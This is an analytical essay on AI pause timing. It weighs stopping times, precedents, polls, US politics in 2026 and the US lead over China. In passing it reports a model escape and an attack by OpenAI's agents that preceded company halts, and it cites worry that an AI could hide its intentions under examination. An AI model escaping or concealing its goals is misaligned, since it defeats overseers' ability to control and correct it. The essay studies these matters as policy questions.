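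AI companies have sometimes stopped development without having promised to, so the record since February is better than the change of policy might suggest. Anthropic paused twice in the nine months after it gave up its pledge. Amodei has also said that it held back Claude Mythos from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", although that was only a release delay. OpenAI acted on its own safety framework when it decided that Astra might be critically good at hacking. But the companies' halts lasted from 11 days to a couple of months, and each company kept selling its existing products. None is yet known to have given up the lead, or a year's revenue growth, to stay stopped.

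### Orders and laws

The closest a government has come to ordering a halt was in the early summer of 2026, when the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 for about 18 days. It used existing export controls, the rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The restriction limited access to a finished model and did not require Anthropic to stop training the next one. Around the same time, the government asked OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6.

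People discussing Grace's post took the controls as evidence that Washington can restrain an AI company quickly when it wants to. That seems right, but the case shows more about how quickly government can act than about how quickly development could be stopped. One reader called a pause on public release without a pause on development in many ways worse than useless. Another thought such a pause was roughly neutral for safety, because it slightly weakens the incentive to develop stronger models but greatly reduces outside scrutiny of them. Officials could act fast because they already had a power they could use, but no existing power is plainly designed to stop a training run.

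Without such a power, a government needs a law. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares lawmaking to Treebeard, a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to greet another tree while an army is cutting down his forest. Recent AI laws support the comparison. California's legislature received SB 53 in January 2025 and the law took effect a year later, but the whole effort took nearly two years, counting a stronger bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. All three laws are mainly about transparency and risk management, and companies would fight much harder against a law that stopped their main business.

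Manheim argued in 2023 that even a bill passed the day after it was proposed would probably not take effect for months or years, and that court challenges could delay it further. Dario Amodei once recommended starting with transparency laws and using their results to decide which stricter rules were needed. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he also expected powerful AI in one or two years, which leaves no time to pass one law, learn from it and then pass another. He has since asked for mandatory testing.

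Legislatures can act much faster when they are frightened. In 2008 Congress passed a 700-billion-dollar bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, despite voting it down once. But the Treasury already knew the banks and how to pay them. Officials would have to enforce an emergency law against frontier training, and they do not currently have a full list of the data centres to inspect.

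### Treaties

An international pause would take longest. Manheim wrote in 2023 that narrow nuclear treaties between two countries take years to reach negotiations and another three or four years to negotiate, while climate treaties take a decade or more to convene and set targets another decade away. He expected an agreement on AI to come faster if the danger became obvious, just as vaccine development sped up during the COVID-19 pandemic.

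The length of real arms-control talks has varied more than his estimate suggests. The United States and the Soviet Union began negotiating the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) in 1982 and signed it in 1991, and it took effect in 1994. Its successor, New START, took about 21 months from the first round of talks in May 2009 to take effect in February 2011. Its negotiators could reuse definitions, inspection methods and personal contacts from the earlier treaty. An AI agreement would have no such predecessor, so START I is the more natural comparison, although the two sides were not talking for some of those 12 years and a more urgent danger might have sped them up.

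A long notice period could also speed up AI development before a pause begins. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend nuclear tests from the end of October. The United States then set off 37 devices in Nevada in the weeks before the deadline, and the Soviet Union hurried through its own series of tests. AI companies that knew a pause would start in six months would have the same reason to begin their largest training runs early.

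### How far below the danger must a trigger sit?

If AI improves steadily, a longer stopping time requires a trigger to go off at a lower level of capability. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months, as Anthropic estimates. Over a stopping time of *t* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/4), which is about 1.3 in six weeks, 8 in a year and 64 in two years.

The table shows where a trigger would have to be set if catastrophic danger began at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of skilled human work. The 160-hour figure is invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

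| Stopping time | What it might correspond to | Growth while stopping | Latest safe trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | A company halting its own work | under 1 per cent | about 160 hours |
| Six weeks | An emergency law, with time to comply | 1.3x | about 125 hours |
| One year | A state law like SB 53 | 8x | 20 hours |
| Two years | A treaty about as quick as New START | 64x | 2.5 hours |
| Four years | Manheim's upper estimate for negotiating a nuclear treaty | 4,096x | about 2 minutes |

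Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, so a trigger at 2.5 hours would have gone off before that model appeared. A trigger at 20 hours is too high to measure reliably, because METR does not trust its own measurements above 16 hours. On these numbers, people who plan to begin negotiating a treaty when the warning comes have already missed it. People who could rely on a company or an emergency law to stop development would still have some time, but they would need a better measure than the current one.

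How much AI's time horizon grows before development stops depends a lot on the doubling time. At METR's faster estimate of 89 days, the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year and 300-fold in two. At the seven months of its longer trend, it would grow only about threefold and elevenfold. If AI is speeding up AI research, growth will be faster than in the past, and a margin based on past data will be too narrow. Danger also doesn't rise in proportion to the time horizon. A model with eight times the horizon might be hardly more dangerous than before, or it might have become able to escape.

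Much of the stopping time in the lower rows is spent acquiring the authority to stop, and governments can acquire it before they decide to use it. If a law and an agreement with other countries were already in place, stopping might take only the days or weeks in the upper rows. Grace's point about braking is therefore much weaker against people who want to prepare now and stop later than against people who want to put off both.

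### Stopping first and settling the details later

One reader of Grace's post agreed with her conclusion but thought that a basic pause could come quickly. If the US government had the political will, it could tell the big American companies to stop, get perhaps 80 per cent of the benefit and work out the details afterwards. On this view, most of the delay comes from building political will rather than implementing the pause. Critics replied that a government would do this only in an emergency, when it might be too late, and that a precautionary pause would come only after a long debate. Another reader described the usual course of events. Campaigners win over politicians and the public, experts work out how to track chips, the first round of international talks fails, and a second produces an agreement to start the pause two years later.

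The halts at OpenAI suggest that a stop could be carried out quickly. The company shut off a broad class of work at once and then spent weeks deciding what to resume, which is a sensible sequence if the danger is immediate. A handful of American companies do most of the frontier training, and a government order to all of them could follow the same pattern. The effect on research is less clear. OpenAI's August halt let smaller training runs continue, and Anthropic's delay has let smaller experiments continue, and in both cases the companies were making their own decisions about their own systems. Officials writing an order in a few days would probably target the largest training runs, because those are easiest to define, and leave out internal use of the newest models, which may by then be doing much of the research.

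An informal halt to nuclear testing worked for a while. In November 1958, about ten weeks after Eisenhower offered to suspend tests, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors and began to negotiate a permanent ban. The moratorium lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a large series of tests it had prepared during the talks. The United States resumed within weeks.

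In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed on a partial ban on nuclear tests after less than two weeks of talks in Moscow. They could agree that quickly because they left out underground tests, having never settled how many inspections were needed to detect them. Governments did not adopt a treaty against all nuclear tests until 1996, and it has still not come into force. For AI, the equivalent of underground tests would be research on training methods and the internal use of finished models, which are harder for inspectors to detect than a very large training run. A rough pause could leave these out and still slow development, but if the details took as long to settle as they did for nuclear testing, the work left out could continue for decades.

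## Does an early pause use up the will for a later one?

The informal halt to nuclear testing collapsed, but the same governments signed a partial ban within two years. If the failed moratorium helped them reach the treaty, a first AI pause might be worth having even if it achieves little by itself. But if people will accept only one halt, governments should save it for when the danger is greatest.

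### Spending will or building it

People who would save a pause for later treat political will as a limited stock, like the "pausing credit" in Grace's list. On the EA Forum, one commenter said that society may get only "one shot" at a pause and attributed the idea to Carl Shulman. Shulman was more cautious when he told 80,000 Hours that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might give up the chance of a later one. He also said that political momentum would be much greater once AI had clearly reached spectacular capabilities.

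An early pause could make a later one harder in several ways. A company that stops alone loses some of its lead. If a government stops everyone and no disaster follows, voters may ignore its next warning. One reader of Grace's post worried about a badly designed pause that would let China catch up, or do so little about immediate risks that powerful opponents could rightly point this out. The reader gave about even odds that an early pause would make a later one more likely.

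Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause, thinks nobody can time a request for one. She thinks a pause becomes more popular as people get used to the idea, and that an accident will lead to one only if people already know of it as a remedy. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made a related argument from American politics in 2022. He wrote that presidents who get a bill through Congress gain approval and find the next bill easier to pass, so influence grows when people see it work. But even if he is right about presidents, much depends on how the first pause ends, because a pause that most people later judged a mistake would hardly count as a success.

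Elmore is mostly talking about campaigning for a pause, while Shulman is talking about the pause itself. Both could be right, since campaigning has not made any company lose its lead or left voters remembering a false alarm. Another forum commenter doubted that an early pause could actually happen, arguing that governments will not agree to one until the public cares much more about AI. By then, the commenter thought, AI will probably be close to the point where Shulman thinks a pause matters most.

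Even a small effect on the chance of a later pause could decide whether an early one is worthwhile. Suppose Davidson is right that a late pause does ten times as much good as an early one. An early pause then does net harm if it lowers the chance of a late one by more than ten percentage points, and is well worth doing if it raises that chance at all. Nobody can estimate the effect that precisely, but earlier halts in other fields give some idea of its direction.

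### What followed earlier halts

In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying genes for toxins, drug resistance or tumours might escape from a laboratory. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume nearly all the work with safeguards matched to the risk. The next year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued similar rules for the research it funded.

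So the first halt led within two years to lasting restrictions, which the scientists had largely proposed themselves. The feared outbreaks never came. NIH began relaxing the rules in 1978, and James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter. When Congress considered binding laws in 1977 and 1978, many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. But this apparent false alarm did not permanently discredit the idea of a moratorium. In 2019, after a Chinese scientist announced the birth of two genetically edited babies, Berg and 17 others called for a global moratorium on editing embryos this way. Governments did not adopt one, although many countries already banned the practice.

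Research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them (gain-of-function research) has been paused several times. In January 2012, influenza researchers who had made bird flu spread between ferrets announced a voluntary pause, which was meant to last 60 days but lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents at US government laboratories, the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. NIH lifted that pause in December 2017, and a government panel began reviewing risky proposals before they received money, though it reviewed only a handful in its first years. In May 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a stricter policy.

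The halts became broader each time, which fits the idea that a first pause makes the next one easier. The 2014 officials could borrow definitions and arguments from 2012, and the 2025 order again worked by withholding money. But each of the government's halts followed a new shock. The first came after the laboratory accidents, and the second came after the Covid-19 pandemic, which some suspected had started in a laboratory. In the quiet years between them, the 2014 pause left behind a weak review process that most researchers never encountered.

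Covid restrictions helped governments act again within the same emergency but made it harder for them to act afterwards. In 2020, New Zealand imposed a national lockdown almost a month after its first case. In August 2021 it did so on the day it found a single new case, because the legal powers, alert levels and wage subsidies already existed. Six months later, protesters were camping outside parliament. By then, more than half of US states had passed laws that weakened officials' powers to impose such measures.

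Some readers of Grace's post used Covid to argue against its claim that doing something once makes it easier to do again. One thought that opponents of the restrictions had had years to organise since then. Others replied that people would respond faster to a visibly deadlier disease, and that governments had learned something useful from the fast American vaccine programme. They also pointed out that lockdowns disrupted everyone's life, whereas most people would hardly notice a halt to AI training. That seems right, and it suggests that fewer people would turn against a pause, though those who did notice would be some of the richest companies in the world and their shareholders.

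Germany's halt came after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan in March 2011. Within days Chancellor Angela Merkel suspended for three months a recent law that let German reactors run longer, and the seven oldest shut down and never restarted. By the end of June parliament had voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023. This is the clearest case of a temporary pause that made a much larger restriction easier. The pause was also hasty, and a court in Hesse later ruled that the state had acted unlawfully in shutting the Biblis plant without first giving the operator a hearing.

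However, the Germans' will to close reactors came before those three months. They had had a strong anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out law in 2002. Britain and France kept their reactors running after the same accident. Elmore similarly expects AI accidents to lead to a pause mainly where people had asked for one beforehand.

In these cases the will to stop came mostly from frightening events, and earlier preparation determined how governments acted on it. That will neither simply ran down with use nor grew steadily. AI companies have behaved similarly. OpenAI's September halt covered more than its August one, but it began only after another escape by a model. Four precedents and a few months at two companies are too little evidence to settle the matter. They suggest that an unnecessary first pause does less damage if its organisers present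 it as a precaution and say beforehand what would end it, as the biologists more or less did in 1974.

### The money at stake

Even if a first pause uses up no will, waiting might make any pause harder. Dickens gives several reasons why stopping at human-level AI would be harder than stopping now. AI that can do most jobs would be extremely valuable, so companies would lobby hard to keep going. It could also do AI research, so a pause might have to stop individuals working at home with the latest model as well as teams of specialists. And an economy in which machines can replace workers would be so unfamiliar that a plan made today might not work.

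Dickens also doubts that a leading company would really use up its lead by pausing at the last minute, as supporters of the surgical pause hope. By stopping, the company would accept a certain loss of profit to avoid the possibility of killing everyone, and another developer might kill everyone anyway. He cannot see executives judging the risk fairly under so much pressure to believe that continuing is safe.

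AI companies' revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*). OpenAI told investors in October that it was earning at a rate of $50 billion a year and expected that rate to reach $70 billion by the end of December, according to a Reuters source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

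On 19 November Anthropic became the first frontier developer to sell shares on a stock exchange. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that it raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. The Paypers puts its value at the end of that day at about $1.8 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive. That is roughly 40 times its annualized revenue for the previous nine months, though a lower multiple of its latest revenue rate. Investors who pay that much expect a lot more growth, and much of that growth depends on better models. A pause of several years could destroy much of the company's value even if sales of current models held up.

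Anthropic's staff have a financial stake too. Mint's *Anthropic IPO raises $81 billion at $1.75 trillion valuation* cites estimates that Amodei and his co-founders each hold shares worth about $20 billion, and that around 2,800 employees may hold at least $1 million each. Safety-minded employees are among the most likely to press for a halt from inside, and many of them would now lose a lot of money if it happened. This may deter them less than it seems, because someone who has $10 million and fears extinction has little reason to risk extinction for $20 million.

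The first evidence since the sale goes against Dickens. UA.News notes that Anthropic announced its six-week delay 11 days after the listing. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in September it would not go public in 2026 while its safety work continued. But both decisions cost little compared with what campaigners want. Anthropic lost no current revenue by starting a training run in January rather than November, and it had already warned investors of the delay. Neither decision shows whether shareholders would accept a two-year pause.

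Dickens mentions one strong reason why a later pause might be easier. The public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, that dislike may grow enough to outweigh the industry's money. He hopes this happens, but doesn't see it as a reason to delay trying for a pause.

Job losses may come too late to build support for a pause before the danger arrives. Irving expects businesses to need years to learn what even current models can do, whereas AI companies use new models in their own research immediately. AI research could therefore become dangerously fast while most people still had their old jobs. Workers who do lose their jobs may also ask for something other than a pause. The models that replaced them would already exist, so halting training would not bring the jobs back, and voters might reasonably prefer compensation or limits on replacing staff. Companies could accept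 either and continue training stronger models.

### What people tell pollsters

American polls show wide unease about AI, but few include a question about a pause. In late September 2026 the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly and 8 per cent too slowly. Among Republicans, 54 per cent thought it was developing too quickly, compared with 76 per cent of Democrats. Another 27 per cent of all respondents chose "about right", according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important that the government keep AI under human control, while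 slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

*Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a CBS News poll published that month, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That is closer to Amodei's position than to Grace's.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. About 80 per cent chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute asked about AI more capable than humans. Nearly two thirds of respondents said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for that policy, and its question included a reassuring condition for lifting the ban, so some respondents may have pictured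 a short delay for testing rather than a halt of many years. Neither survey mentioned what respondents might lose from a slowdown.

Americans are more worried about AI causing hacking and job losses than human extinction, the main worry of most campaigners for a pause. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an autumn 2026 poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 57 per cent called AI bad for society. In the poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent a high risk of human extinction. A third is a large share, but politicians who want votes will start with jobs and data centres, and about two thirds of Americans oppose more data centres. A ban on new data centres would slow the growth of compute, so the campaigns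 against data centres and for a pause could help each other.

The polls use different questions, so they cannot show whether support has grown. None of the figures above separates people who would stop now from people who would stop when danger is close. The figures support the claim that voters would tolerate an early slowdown better than the claim that they are demanding a pause.

### Washington at the end of 2026

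The US government has opposed slowing down for most of the year. In September Trump answered the industry's calls for a slowdown by saying that all the country needs is a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) explains that Trump sees AI mainly as a contest with China, and that he and his allies call the warnings overblown or self-serving. On 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control and stifle" the technology, though he also said that "we have to be very careful" with its bad elements (Hürriyet Daily News, *US opposes globalist regulation of AI*, 2026).

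His administration has been less consistent than his speeches. It began with a hands-off approach that the industry bet heavily on, but it suspended Claude Fable 5 in the early summer and by June was proposing a system for vetting AI models. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some companies came to miss the regulation of the Biden years. The suspension, the first government restriction, did not lead to a stricter one. By the autumn the White House had turned to an accord under which the leading companies police themselves. On 3 December officials and the companies set dates for it, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and by the end of January its board is to have an independent committee that reviews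 compliance. Auditors inside the companies would be useful in a pause, but none of these steps commits anyone to pausing.

Congress may be more willing. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in November and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. A pause would still need either the president's support or enough votes to override his veto, which takes two thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats will hold at least 259 and 56 seats from January, so an override would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Republicans sometimes break with Trump on AI. Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta" de la IA* (2026) reports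 that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against freezing state AI laws for ten years, although Trump later limited those laws by executive order.

In the United States, then, "as soon as possible" may mean after January 2029, when Trump's term ends, unless something changes his mind first. Garekar thinks that major AI laws or global cooperation are unlikely before a major incident. If so, people who want an early pause have reason to prepare for one without expecting it, and supporters of a late pause have to hope that the incident will be survivable but still serious enough to persuade the president.

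### A pause that nobody lifts

Matthew Barnett feared a pause that never ends, rather than a wasted one. In the 2023 debate he estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions with no fixed end date would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years. He thought governments might do this by banning AI outright, by extending a temporary pause as Germany did, or by regulating so strictly that nobody could build anything. His example of the last was the United States, where building nuclear reactors remained legal but capacity had hardly grown since 1990.

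His main reason was that nobody knows how to prove that a system is safe. If the danger is that an AI will hide its intentions even under close examination, a pause until developers have proof might last for decades. He also expected a pause to attract supporters with other motives, such as protecting jobs. He thought that countries would need something like a world government with very intrusive surveillance to keep the pause going as computation got cheaper, and that people would meanwhile wait longer for cures and prosperity. He admitted that he would prefer even a global police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence in 2023 came close to showing one.

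One commenter answered that people and governments would almost certainly give up a pause before they accepted such surveillance, so an indefinite pause would be more likely to collapse than to produce tyranny. Manheim said he wanted indefinite restrictions on dangerous systems but would permit any type of AI that experts found safe. Barnett replied that he did not object to good rules, but that a moratorium usually means not building the technology at all.

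The historical cases partly support Barnett, but less than his list suggests. He counts the 1958 halt to nuclear tests as a temporary measure that governments later made permanent, although they had to negotiate the treaty afresh after the halt collapsed. He lists the recombinant DNA and gain-of-function pauses among those that governments and scientists lifted quickly. The lifted pauses seem to differ in that the people who wanted to resume were well organised and had safeguards to offer. AI companies would certainly be well organised, but whether they would have safeguards depends on the research done during the pause.

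Barnett's worry that an early pause could become impossible to lift also conflicts with the fear that it would use up political will. The same pause cannot both be impossible to lift and leave the public too bored to support another. Critics can say that either might happen, but the remedies differ. Making the first pause visibly worthwhile addresses exhaustion, while an expiry date that takes a new vote to extend addresses permanence. An expiry date would probably help with both, but it would end some pauses before anyone had solved the problem that caused them.

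Waiting until the danger is near does not avoid the risk that a pause becomes permanent. People who stopped AI development after a serious fright would have more reason to keep it stopped than people who had paused as a precaution. But they would have better AI than if they had stopped earlier, so they would lose less from a permanent halt.

### The 2023 letter in hindsight

A six-month pause from April 2023 would have changed little about the models. Altman said that month that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. The first model with a plausible claim to beat GPT-4 was Google's Gemini Ultra, announced in December, so the pause might have delayed Google by some months and OpenAI hardly at all. Amodei's view that nobody would have known how to use the time for safety research is hard to refute, since most of the agents and tests that researchers now rely on did not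 exist yet.

Much of the political work the letter's signatories wanted to do during the pause happened anyway. Within eight months, the American government had ordered companies to report on the training of very powerful models, Britain had held an international summit on AI safety and set up an institute to test models, and Anthropic had published its first scaling policy. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause a year later. It is not clear that a pause would have made either last longer.

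A pause in 2023 would have been useful mainly as a rehearsal. Companies would have had to work out how to check each other and whether competitors can legally agree to slow down. Altman was still discussing the legal question in September 2026, when he said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption from competition law before addressing safety, according to ABC News. But the signatories had no test for when to end the pause, so in October 2023 they would have had to either declare success with unfinished safety protocols or ask for more time. Either could have embarrassed them when they next asked for a halt. The pause would probably have been wasted as research time, and it might not have been worthwhile even as practice.

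The 2023 call for a six-month pause seems to have done more good than harm to later efforts, though we can't know what would have happened without it. Mowshowitz described concerns about fake signatures, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn of extinction by AI, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. The failure to get a pause could also have taught companies that they may ignore such letters. But the letter attracted serious attention at once. Mowshowitz's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* includes a Fox News headline about Democrats and Republicans uniting around calls to regulate AI. Two months later, the heads of several leading laboratories signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that many people who had not signed the first letter signed the second,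 and that he would have been one of them.

Barnett, who thought an indefinite pause was a bad idea, observed in September 2023 that people worried about AI had gone from almost never calling for strict regulation to commonly doing so within about a year. He credited better AI and more public attention, and the letter can explain only part of that attention. Protesters have since claimed more direct effects. One organiser of marches on the companies said in 2026 that a protest had led Anthropic and OpenAI to speak more openly about coordinated slowdowns, but kept the evidence private. In September 2026 the companies' own leaders called for a slowdown, after an attack by OpenAI's agents and the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned of the threat to humanity. By then the industry had been arguing about a pause for three and a half years.

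## What changes if rivals keep going?

Amodei and Altman both called for a slowdown, but neither offered to stop for long while competitors carried on. A developer or country that stops alone and wants to resume in first place can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. The case for waiting until the danger is near is strongest when rivals keep going.

### Spending a lead

In Scott Alexander's example of a surgical pause, China is two years behind, so the West stops for just under two years when it is close to building dangerous AI. The real lead is probably shorter. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and American companies are 24 months from building dangerous AI. The table shows when each country gets there if both work at the same speed, and how long they are tied before then. All the numbers are illustrative.

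| Who pauses for nine months | US reaches danger | China reaches danger | Time spent level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | month 24 | month 33 | none |
| The US alone, now | month 33 | month 33 | 24 months |
| The US alone, from month 23 | month 33 | month 33 | 1 month |
| Both, now | month 33 | month 42 | none |

An American pause cannot delay the danger past month 33, because China reaches it by then whatever America does. The early and late unilateral pauses each give safety researchers nine extra months. In the early pause, they study today's models, and the two countries then run a close race for two years. In the late pause, they study models just short of the danger, and the close race lasts a month.

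Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, argues that a close race is bad for safety because companies feel more pressure to release models without careful testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Shulman objected to early voluntary pauses for much the same reason.

However, the late pause works only if somebody can recognise month 23. A cautious government would want a margin of about two years for errors and delays, and a nine-month lead doesn't cover that. If America stopped two years before the danger, it would be making the early pause in the table. So a country acting alone has to identify the danger point to within a few months, and the measurements available in 2026 are too uncertain for that.

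### How long are the leads?

By Amodei's figures, an American company is rarely more than a few months ahead of the next one, and the United States is rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Anthropic's lead was three months, its six-week delay could use up half of it.

Estimates of the American lead over China mostly compare the best public models on benchmarks. In May 2026 Anthropic put the lead at "at least several months" and called such estimates uncertain. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gives "several months or more" across tests ranging from mathematics to long agent tasks. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on its capability index, with gaps from 4 to 14 months.

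The gap between closed models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, is roughly how long a capability takes to reach people no pause could bind, including criminals. The AI Security Institute's trends report put it at four to eight months at the end of 2025. The gap is a poor guide to China's position. Chinese companies have published many of the strongest open models, but Anthropic says they now seem to be keeping their best ones private.

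American companies also hold models back, so comparing release dates may understate their lead. Mowshowitz thinks the lead over China is longer than Amodei claims, especially if measured by how soon China could advance the frontier by itself (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that is behind can copy methods that others have shown to work, but if the leaders stopped, it would have nobody to copy once it caught up. China might then match today's American models in nine months but take much longer than 24 more months to reach the danger, in which case an American pause at any time would gain more than the table suggests.

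China is short of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis forecasting that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also cites a study estimating that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its export controls. If both countries put the same share of their chips into training, that would be a lead of only 8 to 11 months, because compute and methods combined are growing 15 to 30 times a year.

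Anthropic believes that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 by closing loopholes in the controls and stopping Chinese companies from copying American models. Anthropic competes with those companies, so it also has a commercial interest in these policies. If it is right about the lead, waiting would give America more time to use for a pause, but the paper doesn't commit Anthropic or the government to using any of it that way.

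### What shortens a lead during a pause

If a company stops training but keeps selling its models, rivals can copy models that are no longer improving. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of doing this illicitly on a large scale. Withholding the best models would make distillation harder, but it would also reduce revenue and leave outsiders less able to examine the models.

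Theft is worse than rivals' own progress, because somebody who steals a model's weights closes the whole lead at once. A theft on the first day of a nine-month pause would defeat its purpose. Anthropic's delay is partly meant to prevent this. Tech Trenches notes that the company's October filing gave protecting its weights from theft as the reason, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists it beside alignment among the aims Amodei gave in November. A country that plans to pause late needs good security before then, because its models will be the ones most worth stealing.

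People can also leave for laboratories in countries without a pause, and Belrose pointed out that remote work might let them do so without moving. Few would leave during a six-week pause, but many might during a two-year one, and they would take the leader's methods with them.

Chips can reach rivals through other countries. On 16 November the US government announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there (Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*). Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The same week, Trump suggested that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. American policy can therefore lengthen or shorten the US lead while its companies pause.

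### Partial pauses

In 2023, Holden Karnofsky wanted a worldwide pause, but he was unsure about campaigning for one because he thought the result might be a partial pause. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others. Governments might ban large training runs but not better methods or more chips, and progress after the ban might then be extraordinarily fast, with a more intense international race. If the rules relied on companies' honesty, the people most worried about AI might drop out of developing it. Or governments might restrict the release of models but not their training.

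He did not think every partial pause would be bad. With very low confidence, he thought an American law against training runs larger than the biggest so far would probably do good if the public broadly supported it, even with weak enforcement and no foreign partners. Such a law would show other countries how serious the threat was and might bring them in. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if enforcement was patchy, chips and methods were unaffected, and the next president would probably overturn it. Trump could order a halt much faster than Congress could legislate one, so a sudden American pause in the next two years might well be of this second kind.

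Karnofsky's first case seriously challenges the table's assumption that China would continue even if the United States paused. If an American pause persuaded China to stop too, stopping early would not use up any of the lead. There is little evidence about how likely that is. The moratorium on nuclear tests began when three governments stopped at about the same time, but they had already agreed to begin negotiations.

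Belrose expected the opposite response. She argued that advanced AI could bring each country so much wealth and military power that it would refuse to sign an agreement, or sign and continue in secret. Governments outside the pause would try to attract investment, while companies in participating countries would look for gaps in the rules, for example by training models with fewer weights than the limit and using them more efficiently. She also feared that countries that had paused would be tempted to attack those that had not, and quoted Yudkowsky's view that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

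Pausing later would not remove these dangers. A rival that saw America stop just short of very powerful AI would have even more reason to continue. The illegal laboratories Belrose imagined, which train on computers in countries outside the pause, would also have more to gain.

Dickens doubts that executives could soundly judge the last safe moment. That doubt is strongest for a developer acting alone, which would also have to judge when it is safe to resume, with a rival perhaps weeks behind. Mowshowitz has a similar complaint about Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it could no longer build AI safely. He sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would realise this had happened, and then stop. Anthropic's recent delays show that its leaders will accept some disadvantage when a rival is close, but not that they would accept losing first place.

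Someone who agrees with Shulman about early pauses and with Dickens about late ones will see little use in one developer pausing alone at any time, and will think rivals need to stop too.

### If the rivals stop too

In the last row of the table, both countries stop now for nine months. American companies still reach the danger in month 33, but China is still nine months behind them. America could then pause again by itself just before the danger, delaying it until month 42. A pause by both countries does not use up anyone's lead, so pausing early need not leave less time for a pause later.

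An international pause removes one of the main arguments for waiting, though not the arguments about better research and limited political will. It can also last longer than the lead over rivals, so its organisers can start well before the danger and allow for mistakes about how close it is.

Under an agreement that covers only American companies, none of them would lose its place to another, but China could catch up with all of them. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would allow the companies to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every American company joined, they would keep their commercial advantages over one another, although Chinese competitors would still gain. Keeping the national lead would require China to slow down as well, either by agreement or for lack of chips. Amodei proposes both safety talks and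 strict export controls.

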